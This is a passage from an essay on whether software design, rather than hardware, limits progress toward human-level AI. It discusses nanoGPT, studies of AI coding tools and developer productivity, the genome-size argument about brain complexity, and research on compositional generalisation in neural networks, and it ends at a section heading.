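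The example also weakens Lanier's case for a reason unrelated to price. Lanier admitted that speech recognition had improved, and said he was not being entirely fair to software. Speech recognition programs learned from recordings, and Kurzweil's point that such programs are less brittle has turned out to be a better reply than his productivity estimate.

### Short programs that learn

The program that trains a language model can be very short. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published a teaching example called nanoGPT, which has about 300 lines of code to define the network and about 300 more to train it. Given enough text and a few days on eight powerful chips, it reproduces the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. nanoGPT uses PyTorch, a large library that does the calculus and runs the chips, but PyTorch isn't necessary. Karpathy later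 wrote a simple trainer for the same model without it, in about 1,000 lines of plain C.

Brooks's explanation of why large programs are hard does not apply to the network itself. He wrote that nobody can scale up a program merely by repeating the same elements at a larger size, but developers scale up a neural network in almost exactly that way. Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024 ranged from 8 billion weights in 32 layers to 405 billion in 126 layers, all with essentially the same design. The largest has about fifty times as many weights as the smallest, but Meta's programmers did not have to write fifty times as much code. Brooks had seen something similar on a small scale in expert systems. He thought their most important advance was separating the complexity of the application from the program. People still had to write the rules for an expert system, whereas a neural network gets the equivalent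 from data.

Lanier considered whether somebody could run a neural network on Linux and wait for Moore's law to make it large enough for a moment of insight, and he rejected the idea. He objected that, in every example he knew, a layer of a system that can change fast cannot change very much. Germs, for example, evolve resistance to a drug quickly but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Trained networks are a counterexample. Within weeks or months, training can turn random weights into a system that translates and writes programs, while the code underneath hardly changes.

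Neural networks also tolerate errors and damage better than hand-written programs do. A language model usually gives a sensible answer to a misspelled question, and it usually keeps working when a few of its weights are damaged. But networks have odd failures of their own. For example, an image classifier can mislabel a photograph after changes too small for a person to see.

However, a company cannot build a leading model with 600 lines of code. D. Sculley and other engineers at Google wrote in a 2015 paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, that a mature system might contain at most 5 per cent machine learning code. The rest connects the learning program to everything else. Developers of language models need programs to collect text, remove duplicates and filter out rubbish, and others to split the training among thousands of chips and recover when one breaks. During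 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, most of them due to faulty hardware. Its engineers had automated recovery so well that the chips still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training.

Evaluation brings back some of what Brooks called essential difficulty. To train a model on problems that a program can check, someone has to decide what counts as a correct answer and write the checker. A badly written checker rewards wrong answers, just as a bad specification leads to the wrong program. This work grows with the number of abilities developers want to train this way, so Lanier's complaint about programmers applies most strongly here today. Even so, one checker can work for thousands of problems, and nobody has to write the solutions.

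### What AI coding tools have done for programmers

AI might now remove any bottleneck caused by the slow growth of programmers' productivity, though the first careful test suggested otherwise. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. For each of 246 tasks, chance decided whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

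That result is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones, though both results are consistent with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without it. These were probably the tasks where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain is likely to be larger. Developers in the first trial also badly misjudged their own speed, which is a reason to be cautious about what programmers report in surveys.

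*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output within twelve months, measured in pull requests (batches of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check). Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44. After allowing for other changes at the company, the paper attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI. The size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools, and two stricter methods gave smaller effects that might be due to chance. The company was also an unusually favourable place to try AI, with no limit on what developers could spend.

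One comparison by He and colleagues tests Lanier's point about legacy code. In code collections started since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44 per cent. In older collections the gain was about 12 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. The newer code also uses more modern languages and tools, so age may not fully explain the difference. METR's second trial does not show the same pattern. Its new developers, some of whom worked on younger and smaller projects, gained less than the returning ones, but the trial's estimates are too imprecise to be strong evidence against the result from He and colleagues.

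The largest study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), compares coding with finished products, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work unsupervised, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of related changes), but published only 1.3 times as many releases. More new apps appeared in most of the app marketplaces the study examined, but total use of new apps did not rise.

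### Does the gap support Brooks?

Brooks's reasoning fits these numbers fairly well. Let *f* be the share of the work behind a release that consists of writing code, and suppose AI makes that part *s* times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

If *s* is 17 and the whole job is 1.3 times faster, *f* is about a quarter. Even if writing code took no time at all, releases would rise by only about a third. Counting lines of code exaggerates the gain, because AI tools can write long-winded code, but counting commits instead raises *f* only to a little over a third. Either way, most of the work is something other than writing code, as Brooks believed.

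Demirer and colleagues describe the same effect with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of zero means that two inputs are as useless apart as a left and a right shoe. They estimate 0.25 for AI's output and human effort. Suppose one stage of production combines an amount *X* from AI with human effort *H*, and both count equally. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

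output = (½*X*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3).

If *X* and *H* both start at 1, output is 1. As *X* grows without limit and *H* stays the same, output approaches the cube root of 2, about 1.26. An unlimited supply of AI-written code would therefore raise the output of that stage by only about 26 per cent.

Some of the gap may come from how output is counted. A release can contain one small repair or a year's work, and a team that publishes on a fixed schedule will put more into each release without publishing more often. Among the developers that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 while the number of pull requests doubled. The poor sales of new apps are not evidence for Brooks either. His argument was about the work of building software, and the apps may sell poorly because they are bad or because users have not found them yet.

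The equations also assume that people keep doing the remaining work at their old speed. Brooks could assume this in 1986, when the AI he knew could not design or test a program. A study by He and colleagues found that this is already changing for code review. As pull requests multiplied, the share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but this crude measure misses many defects. Brooks was right that specification, design and testing are the hard part, but that does not mean only people can do them.

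The gap also matters less to a company developing AI than to one selling apps. An AI company's researchers can use a change to their training program the same day, without needing customers to adopt it. They still have to find out whether the change is an improvement, which takes experiments and computing time as well as code.

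## What does the size of the genome show about how hard the brain is to design?

The genome, the full set of a person's DNA, would take up less computer memory than many commercial programs. By 2001, Kurzweil was already arguing that if so little information is enough to grow a brain, the brain's design must be simpler than it looks. He used the same argument against Allen and Greaves in 2011.

DNA has four chemical letters, and the human genome is about 3.1 billion letters long. Each letter takes two bits to specify, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 million bytes. Most human cells contain two copies, one from each parent, but these are nearly identical, so the second adds little information.

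A list of the brain's connections would be much longer. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, assumed 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, because log₂(10^11) is about 37. Listing where every connection goes therefore takes

10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits,

or about 460 terabytes, without recording how strong any connection is. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

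A roundworm's genome is big enough to list the connections between its neurons. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculated that a table of every possible connection among the worm's 302 neurons takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome can store 200 million. Human DNA can only contain rules for growing a brain and for changing it with experience. Such rules can be much shorter than a description of what they produce. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size, although such a grid would not be very intelligent.

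Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak argued in *Lost in translation* (2019) that chance and feedback must determine the wiring that the genome doesn't specify. A developing brain produces about twice as many neurons as it keeps, and which ones survive depends partly on what happens during development. Different brains should therefore end up with different wiring that does the same job. Even the circuit of about 30 neurons that drives the lobster's gut produces the same rhythm with different settings in different animals. So someone designing a brain would not have to get 100 trillion connections right one by one.

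### Kurzweil's compressed genome

Kurzweil got a still smaller figure for the genome by compressing it. In his 2001 reply to Lanier on Edge, he started with 800 million bytes and removed redundancies, such as the Alu sequence, which occurs hundreds of thousands of times. He said this left 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, gave 30 to 100 million bytes, also after compressing repeated sequences. In 2010 he put the figure at about 50 million. Readers on Slashdot (2010) quoted him as assigning half of that to the brain, which made 25 million bytes, or "a million lines of code".

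Kurzweil called this compression lossless, meaning that a computer could recover the original exactly, but no known method comes close to his figures. Alu is about 300 letters long, so its million or so copies make up only about a tenth of the genome. The science writer Dynomight writes in *How Much Information is in DNA?* (2025) that repeats of all kinds make up 50 to 60 per cent. Mutations have also made the copies differ, and a lossless program has to record the differences. The best programs that work from a single genome shrink it by only about 25 per cent, to about 580 million bytes.

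Kurzweil's numbers make more sense as guesses about how much of the DNA matters. But his argument hardly depends on them, because even the uncompressed genome is far too small to list the brain's connections.

### Does development add information?

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist Myers responded to a press report of Kurzweil's 2010 talk by objecting that the genome is not a program for the brain. Myers argued that the brain's structure comes from a very long series of interactions between proteins and cells, and that nobody can work it out from the DNA. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to do so. He was replying to people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code, and he claimed that the genome limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with its environment.

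In his second post, *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers compared the genome to a seed that starts a process in which later activity adds more and more information. He argued that the size of the seed does not limit the complexity of the result, just as the number of transistors in an Intel processor does not limit how much software people write for it. He added that cortical neurons differ in shape and connections, and that the genome does not specify these differences.

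In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, the neurologist Steven Novella (2010) mostly sided with Myers. He thought it made no sense to speak of a brain before it interacts with its environment, because a brain organises itself in response to input from the start. For example, the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop properly, and the language areas need exposure to language.

Kolmogorov complexity helps to distinguish what each side got right. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. A few lines of code can print the first billion digits of π, so those digits have low complexity even though they look random. A billion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. No general method can find the shortest program, so compressing a file gives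 only an upper limit on its complexity.

Suppose the laws of chemistry and physics, *L*, turn a genome *G*, a starting cell *C*, an environment *E* and a series of chance events *R* into a brain *B*. Then, apart from a small overhead,

*K*(*B*) ≤ *K*(*L*) + *K*(*G*) + *K*(*C*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*R*).

Interactions between proteins are not a separate term because, however complicated they are, anyone who had the starting conditions, the laws and the chance events could in principle compute the outcome. Myers was wrong if he meant that interactions add information in this sense. But he was right that the genome alone does not limit the complexity of a finished brain, since chance and experience add a great deal of information. The programmers who write the software for the processor in his example are another input of this kind. Kurzweil considers only the brain before experience, which removes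 *E* but leaves *R*, and describing the exact wiring of even a newborn's brain could take many terabytes.

However, a designer does not need to reproduce any particular brain. If many different wirings work, almost any random numbers will do in place of *R*, and the world can supply the experience. The designer only has to write down a procedure that grows some capable brain when given random numbers and an ordinary upbringing. Kurzweil's limit applies fairly well to that procedure if the cell and the laws of chemistry do not add too much information.

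How much information the cell adds to the genome is uncertain. Stanford Engineering's *Making personalized medicine practical* describes a project that compressed a human genome to 2.5 million bytes. The compressed file records only how the genome differs from a reference genome, so it would be useless to someone without the reference. DNA is similarly useless without a living cell to read it. The genome encodes most of a cell's machinery, and the relevant laws of physics can be stated briefly, so the cell may not add much to the total. But nobody has measured this, and a programmer working on an ordinary computer would have to supply whatever the cell provides.

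Dynomight proposed a measure closer to what Kurzweil needed, the "phenotypic Kolmogorov complexity", which is roughly the compressed size of the shortest DNA that would still grow into a person with the same looks and abilities. Dynomight guessed 60 to 750 million bytes, assuming that 2 to 25 per cent of the DNA would be enough. That calculation applies the factor of two bits per letter twice, so the correct range on the same assumptions is 30 to 375 million bytes. Kurzweil's 50 million falls within that range, but both figures are guesses, and Dynomight says nobody knows the answer.

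### Short programs can be hard to find and slow to run

The genome is good evidence that a design for a human-level learner can be short. This weakens Lanier's complaint about slow programmers, since teams have written many programs of more than a million lines. But those teams knew roughly what their programs had to do. The genome's size does not show that the brain's design is easy to find, because a short design can still be hard to find, as a good password is.

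There are 2^200,000,000 possible programs of 25 million bytes, a number with about 60 million digits. Each generation started from designs that already worked, so evolution did not try these programs at random. Even so, Zador notes that selection took hundreds of millions of years and countless quadrillions of animals. Engineers might find a different design with far fewer trials, because they can reason about why something failed and keep the parts that worked, but this argument does not depend on the size of the genome.

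A short program can also take a lot of computation to run. One of the simplest computers that theorists study has only ten instructions but runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. Chemical reactions in billions of cells at once carry out the genome's instructions, and they take about two decades to produce an adult. Simulating all that chemistry would take vastly more computing power than Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates for the brain, which count only the signals in a finished brain.

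Kurzweil therefore needed a program that was both short and efficient, and the genome does not show that one exists. Engineers could leave out the chemistry and use only the wiring rules, but somebody would first have to work out those rules. Kurzweil expected neuroscientists to do this, so the genome argument still depends on the disputed question of how quickly they will understand the brain.

Michael Nielsen compared human and chimpanzee DNA in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his textbook on neural networks. The two differ at about 125 million letters, or 250 million bits. Nielsen assumed that half of this concerns the brain, which leaves 125 million bits, or about 16 million bytes. He estimated that this is as much information as about 30 copies of the King James Bible contain, too much for one person to understand but perhaps not for a group of specialists.

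Nielsen guessed that most of the interesting principles of human thought lie in this difference, though he admitted that chimpanzees are already remarkable thinkers. The 16 million bytes are like a software update, which is useful only to someone who has the earlier version. An engineer who starts without a chimpanzee's brain also has to find whatever the two species share.

He found the evidence for a simple algorithm inconclusive. In an experiment reported in 2000, Mriganka Sur's team redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That tissue developed a rougher version of the structures found in the visual cortex, and the ferrets could learn to respond to lights. This suggests that different parts of the cortex share a way of learning, though the tests measured only very crude vision. But Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, pointed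 to the brain's hundreds of differently built regions and thought that intelligence came from this diversity rather than from a single principle.

### How much can a small genome build in?

Zador thought the genome encodes much more than a good learning procedure. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. A learning procedure can't explain these abilities, because the animals have had little or no experience to learn from.

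Zador argued that training a neural network has to replace both evolution and a lifetime's learning, so comparing it only with what a child learns is misleading. He suggested that the genome's small size might even help, because rules that must wire billions of neurons cannot cover every special case and may therefore work better in new situations. He noted that a species of lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human, so a larger human genome was possible. The comparison also suggests that the length of a genome is an unreliable measure of how complicated an animal is.

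Zador, Shuvaev and their colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks, with a small network representing the genome and a large one representing the brain. Each unit in the large network had a label made of ones and zeros. The small network took the labels of two units and calculated the weight of the connection between them, so it could generate all the large network's weights without storing them.

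The researchers trained the large network on a task for a short time, then trained the small network to imitate the resulting weights. The large network started the next round with this imperfect imitation. After hundreds of rounds, they measured how well the large network did with the weights the small network generated and no further training.

A network with about 636,000 parameters identified 98 per cent of handwritten digits correctly after ordinary training. A "genome" 322 times smaller generated a network that got 94 per cent right without further training, and one 1,038 times smaller generated a network that got 79 per cent right, where guessing would give 10. On small colour photographs of things such as cats and aeroplanes, a network generated from a genome 92 times smaller got 76 per cent right, compared with 89 per cent for the fully trained network. In the video game *BeamRider*,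 a network generated from a genome about 3,500 times smaller played almost as well as a trained one.

The team also trained a simulated cheetah to run. After ordinary training, it often moved in odd ways, such as sliding on its back. With 4.9-fold compression, it ran normally from the first attempt. When the researchers made gravity 50 per cent stronger, it also adapted faster than a cheetah with uncompressed weights. This supports Zador's suggestion that a small genome favours general solutions, but other results were less encouraging. The compressed networks started from a higher level but then learned no faster than others, and a "genome" trained on digits slightly slowed learning on a new task, recognising clothes.

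These experiments make it more believable that a small genome can build in useful abilities, though the compression is far short of the 600,000-fold gap for the human brain. They also show that finding a short description can take a lot of training. For the digits, each of the 500 rounds used a sixth of the training images, so the large network went through the equivalent of about 83 full passes through the images, compared with about 20 in ordinary training. The method also had an advantage over evolution, because the researchers copied what each network had learned back into its "genome", and animals do not pass on what they have learned in this way.

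### Innate drives and the learning system

If the genome can hold only a limited amount of detail, it matters which parts of the brain that detail specifies. In Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes a theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and the cerebellum, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The learning subsystem starts with very little knowledge. The steering subsystem is mostly fixed from birth and controls reflexes, drives and rewards, such as hunger or a baby's interest in faces.

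The theory has to explain how fixed circuits can respond to things that did not exist when they evolved. Somebody may feel ashamed of a mistake in front of a famous scientist, but no gene can encode the idea of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that some circuits learn to predict how the steering subsystem is about to react, and so connect a simple inborn reaction to learned concepts. The genome then needs to specify only the reaction and the means of attaching it to new concepts.

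Counts of cell types are evidence of where the genome's detail goes. In 2023 several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain, which sort neurons by the genes they use. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint that reviews this work, reports that the greatest variety is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but largely repeat the same types. The number of types grows more slowly than the number of neurons in the learning regions and faster in the steering regions. The preprint suggests that reflexes need custom-built circuits. Swallowing, for instance, requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order without letting food into the airway.

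On this view, the design of the learning system could be much shorter than Kurzweil's 25 million bytes, and much of the rest could specify drives that an AI might not need. It would also explain how the human cortex grew to about twice the size of a chimpanzee's in some six million years, since evolution could add more copies of the same circuits. But the number of cell types doesn't measure how much information the design contains. Neurons that use different genes can do similar work, and a few changes to a cortical circuit might matter a great deal for intelligence. Byrnes's theory also inspired the preprint, so the preprint is not an independent test of it. Marblestone himself calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

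Marblestone thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have done much less to explore what a system should be trained to do. This is less encouraging for the optimists, because if the steering subsystem's rewards are what make human learning so effective, the missing software may be in the part of the brain with the most complicated design.

### The comparison with language models

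Trained language models are similarly much larger than the code that describes them. A few hundred lines of code can define and train one, while the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 billion bytes at two bytes each.

But the training code is not a complete recipe, because the weights also depend on the training text. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by adolescence, around 100,000 times fewer. Children also learn by seeing, touching and experimenting, but the difference still suggests that the genome may contain something useful for learning that the training code lacks. We cannot infer from a few hundred lines of code how long that missing part would be.

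The comparison also fails because the genome and a language model's code have to specify different things. The model's code fixes which units connect to each other, and training changes only the strengths of those connections. In the brain, growth and experience affect which neurons connect. The genome also has to specify how to build the hardware, whereas the model's code runs on chips that other people designed.

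Nielsen doubted that anyone would ever find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements AI. Karpathy's nanoGPT is shorter than that. But even if code that short produced human-level AI, it would prove Nielsen wrong only if the trillions of words of human writing used to train it don't count as part of the program.

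## Does intelligence need a built-in cognitive architecture?

Many cognitive scientists thought that a mind needs an architecture, a built-in organisation that determines what it can represent and how it learns, and that no amount of data would replace it. If they were right, researchers have to work out that organisation before faster computers can produce human-level AI.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long argued that much of the mind's structure is innate, dismissed the hardware forecasts when *IEEE Spectrum* asked him about the singularity in 2008. He said that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Moravec and Kurzweil could have agreed with that, and Pinker did not say what the missing program had to contain. Other cognitive scientists did, and some of their claims were specific enough to test.

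### Thoughts with reusable parts

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn criticised connectionism, the project of explaining the mind as a neural network. They argued that human abilities come in related groups, a property they called systematicity. For example, anybody who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". They explained this by proposing that thoughts are compositional, meaning that the mind assembles them from reusable parts. The mind combines symbols for John, Mary and seeing into something like saw(John, Mary), and it can form saw(Mary, John) because that thought uses the same symbols and the same way of combining them.

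Reasoning works similarly. "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" implies that somebody introduced Bill to Claire. A symbolic program draws this conclusion by replacing the first name with "somebody", and the same step works for every name it stores. A neural network may not have a separate part that represents Ann, so a network that draws the conclusion from a sentence about Ann may fail to draw it from the same sentence about Dan.

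*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the point with a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The easiest way to store it is as a list. But a list with one sentence missing would work just as well for the other three, so a list cannot explain why every speaker of the language has all four. A theory with two names and a relation explains this immediately.

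Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network could behave systematically. It could implement a symbolic system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program, and they thought networks were useful to psychology only in that role. So a network that passes every behavioural test does not refute them. This matters less to a forecaster, because an AI that reliably recombines ideas is equally capable whether or not anyone can explain how it does so.

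The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, one of their main opponents, showed how a network could have reusable parts. He represented each word and each grammatical role by a vector, a list of numbers. "John saw Mary" then contains the sum

*S* = *j* ⊗ *s* + *m* ⊗ *o*,

where *j* and *m* stand for John and Mary, *s* and *o* for subject and object, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. If *s* and *o* have length 1 and are at right angles, multiplying *S* by *s* gives back *j*, so the network can recover who did the seeing. Swapping *j* and *m* gives "Mary saw John" from the same four vectors. But Smolensky had to design this arrangement himself, and he agreed that symbolic systems get systematicity almost for free while networks need ingenuity.

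### How much do engineers have to build in?

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of deep learning, gave a simple example of the difficulty in 1998. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he then entered 1111, it typically answered 1110. The reason lies in how training changes a weight:

change in weight = −*η* × *e* × *x*,

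where *x* is the number coming in along the connection, *e* is the error signal at the other end and *η* sets the size of the step. The last digit was 0 in every example, so *x* was 0 and the weights leading from that digit never changed. The unit for the last digit of the answer had meanwhile learned always to give 0. People see that the answer is whatever the input was, and Marcus concluded that minds need built-in operations on variables, placeholders that can stand for anything.

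Engineers can fix this particular failure by making the network use the same weights for every digit, as some image networks do for every patch of a picture. This is built-in structure, as Marcus wanted, but it is very general and takes little code.

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI company, announced programs that had mastered Go by playing against themselves, without human examples, and described them as starting "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, called such claims overstated because DeepMind's engineers had supplied the rules of the game and a tree search, a procedure that explores possible sequences of moves. He wanted AI researchers to pay more attention to innateness, and his candidates for what to build in included representations of objects, places and causes, and operations on variables. DeepMind's later program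 MuZero learned to predict the effects of moves for itself and still matched its predecessor at Go and chess, but it kept the tree search.

So nobody in this debate defends a completely blank slate. The participants disagree about how much engineers must build in, and whether that has to include knowledge of particular subjects, such as physical objects and other people.

### The ingredients that Lake and his colleagues listed

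*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) gave the most detailed account of what neural networks then lacked. It began with knowledge that babies have very early, which Lake and his colleagues called "start-up software". This includes intuitive physics: two-month-olds already expect an object to persist, to move along a continuous path and not to pass through other objects. Adults can judge by looking whether a tower of wooden blocks will fall, and what would happen if someone glued two blocks together or made the grey ones out of lead. Lake and his colleagues favoured the theory that people run a rough mental simulation, like the physics engine in a video game. Facebook's PhysNet (2016), a neural network, matched people at judging photographs of small towers, but it needed 100,000 to 200,000 training scenes to learn that one judgement.

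Babies also have an intuitive psychology and expect people to pursue goals efficiently. If B stops A from reaching a box, B seems to be hindering A, unless the box contains something harmful that A does not know about and B is protecting A. A program that relied on visual cues would need a new exception for each such case, whereas one that represented A's goals and beliefs could work out whether B was hindering or protecting A. The age at which babies judge helpers and hinderers is less certain than Lake and his colleagues suggested, since a replication across dozens of laboratories, published in 2024, found that babies did not prefer the helper.

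On this account, people learn by building causal models, which represent how things come about. Someone who sees an unfamiliar letter can work out which pen strokes produced it, and can then recognise it in another person's handwriting or write it herself. Compositionality makes this quicker, because she already knows the strokes. So does learning to learn, because she knows from earlier alphabets how much a letter can vary. Lake and two colleagues had written a program with these three ingredients that could identify a new letter from a single example about as well as people, who made errors 4 per cent of the time. The best neural network prepared with the same five alphabets had an error rate of 23 per cent. However, the programmers had built the idea of pen strokes into their system by hand, which is unusually easy to do for letters.

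Lake and his colleagues claimed that people have these ingredients by the time they learn such tasks, and that neural networks mostly lacked them. They took no position on whether the ingredients are innate.

### Practice time on Frostbite

Their best-known comparison uses *Frostbite*, a 1983 Atari game. The player jumps between moving ice floes to collect blocks for an igloo, avoids bears and birds, and must get inside before time runs out. DeepMind had trained a network called DQN on 49 Atari games, from scratch on each, and compared it with a professional games tester who got about two hours' practice per game. DQN played *Frostbite* for the equivalent of 924 hours, about 460 times as long as the tester practiced, but scored less than a tenth as well.

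Improved versions reached 83 and 96 per cent of the tester's score, but they still learned slowly. One was hardly better than random play after two hours and had reached 46 per cent after 231 hours. Two of the article's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the tester within 20 minutes of practice. People can also switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend only narrowly, with little or no new practice, whereas DQN would have needed retraining.

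A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because the people had a lifetime of experience and DQN had none. Lake and colleagues replied that this was their point, because people never start from scratch, so a machine that learns as they do must also bring knowledge to a new task. The reply is reasonable, but it means the hours measure how much prior knowledge helps, and we can't use them to determine whether that knowledge came from genes or from childhood.

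The gap on Atari games has since shrunk a lot. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Weirui Ye and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. After two hours' play per game, its median score across 26 games was 109 per cent of the human score. On *Frostbite*, however, it scored only about 300 points, against the human tester's 4,335. In 2023 another system, BBF, scored about 2,400 after the same playing time. Both systems started with random weights and no knowledge of objects such as the bears and igloos in *Frostbite*. EfficientZero's success supports the view of Lake and his colleagues that building models is valuable, though it learned its models from play, without a built-in intuitive physics.

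### Recombining known commands

Compositionality has had the most thorough experimental test of all the ingredients. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) created 20,910 commands, such as "jump twice" and "walk around left", from 13 words. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, to turn each command into a sequence of actions. The networks included LSTMs, then the leading design for language.

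When the researchers chose the training commands at random, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the remaining ones right. Training on only 4 per cent of the commands was enough for about 93 per cent accuracy. But the networks did badly when the new commands differed systematically from the training commands. After training on commands that needed up to 22 actions, the best network was right on only 20.8 per cent of those that needed 24 or more.

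The test closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument used the word "jump". In training, networks saw "jump" only on its own, but saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. A person who knows "walk twice" and learns "jump" can work out "jump twice". The best network got 1.2 per cent of the new commands containing "jump" right. Its internal representation of "run" was close to those of "walk" and "look", but its representation of "jump" was not close to any other, so it had no basis for treating "jump" as the same sort of word. The score for "turn left" was 90.3 per cent. The networks had also seen that phrase only on its own, but the action it names is part of many other commands, such as "walk left".

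Lake and Baroni then added a few combinations that included "jump" to the training data. With eight, accuracy on the rest rose to 38 per cent, and with 32 it reached 88 per cent. The networks could learn to use the word, but they needed dozens of examples where a person needs one. Lake and Baroni suggested that this helps to explain why neural networks need so much data.

Other researchers tried to fix the networks by changing their design. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports much better results from a network that handles the arrangement of words separately from their meanings. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes work in which convolutional networks also did better, but made errors that followed no rule. At that stage the evidence favoured the critics, since a standard network failed and built-in structure helped.

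### A standard network with different training

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) got a standard network to succeed by changing only its training. They used a small Transformer, the 2017 architecture behind most large language models, with about 1.4 million weights. They trained it on 100,000 miniature languages, each with its own randomly generated rules. In one language, "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "repeat three times", so "dax fep" means three red circles. In the next, the same words mean something else, so memorising meanings was useless and the network had to learn to work out each language from a few examples.

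Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same kind of task, with 14 examples and 10 new phrases. The people gave exactly the answer the rules required 80.7 per cent of the time, and the network did so 82.4 per cent of the time. On phrases whose answers were longer than any in the examples, the people scored 72.5 per cent and the network 77.8 per cent. The close match is partly deliberate, because the researchers put human-like errors into the training answers at roughly the rate people make them. The best of the trained networks made no errors when it gave its most likely answer each time.

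On the old "jump" test, the same method had an error rate of 0.22 per cent, compared with 99.27 per cent for a Transformer with ordinary training. The newer architecture had therefore not solved the problem by itself. The researchers supplied a little knowledge through the training, by swapping meanings among words of the same type.

Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but their results limit that claim. Their network's error rate stayed at 100 per cent on commands that required longer sequences of actions, and on three kinds of unfamiliar sentence structure in another benchmark. They wrote that the method does not automatically extend to forms of generalisation the network has not practised. They did not claim that children learn this way.

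Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the network again and found more failures. None of its practice languages had a word that produced more than eight circles, so its practice included "repeat five times" but never "repeat nine times". It did poorly on rules even slightly outside its practice, and was unsystematic on many problems within it. They also repeated Fodor and Pylyshyn's point that systematic behaviour would still need an explanation. The failures are more damaging for AI than the lack of an explanation, though a network this small is weak evidence about models hundreds of thousands of times larger.

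Large language models seem to acquire some of this ability without special practice. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that they can generalise compositionally from examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights. It suggests this is because predicting some ordinary text requires combining new ideas as they appear, so training on enough text includes the sort of practice that Lake and Baroni arranged. *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* found that both language models and people generalised more systematically from invented languages with more regular structure.

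Reviewers still disagree about how closely neural networks resemble people. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) concludes that the gap is "smaller than ever before", but notes that small changes to the input can still alter a network's behaviour unexpectedly. It adds that people also follow rules imperfectly, so a perfectly symbolic system would be a poor model of them. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) maintains that networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality.

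### Learning physics and language from less data

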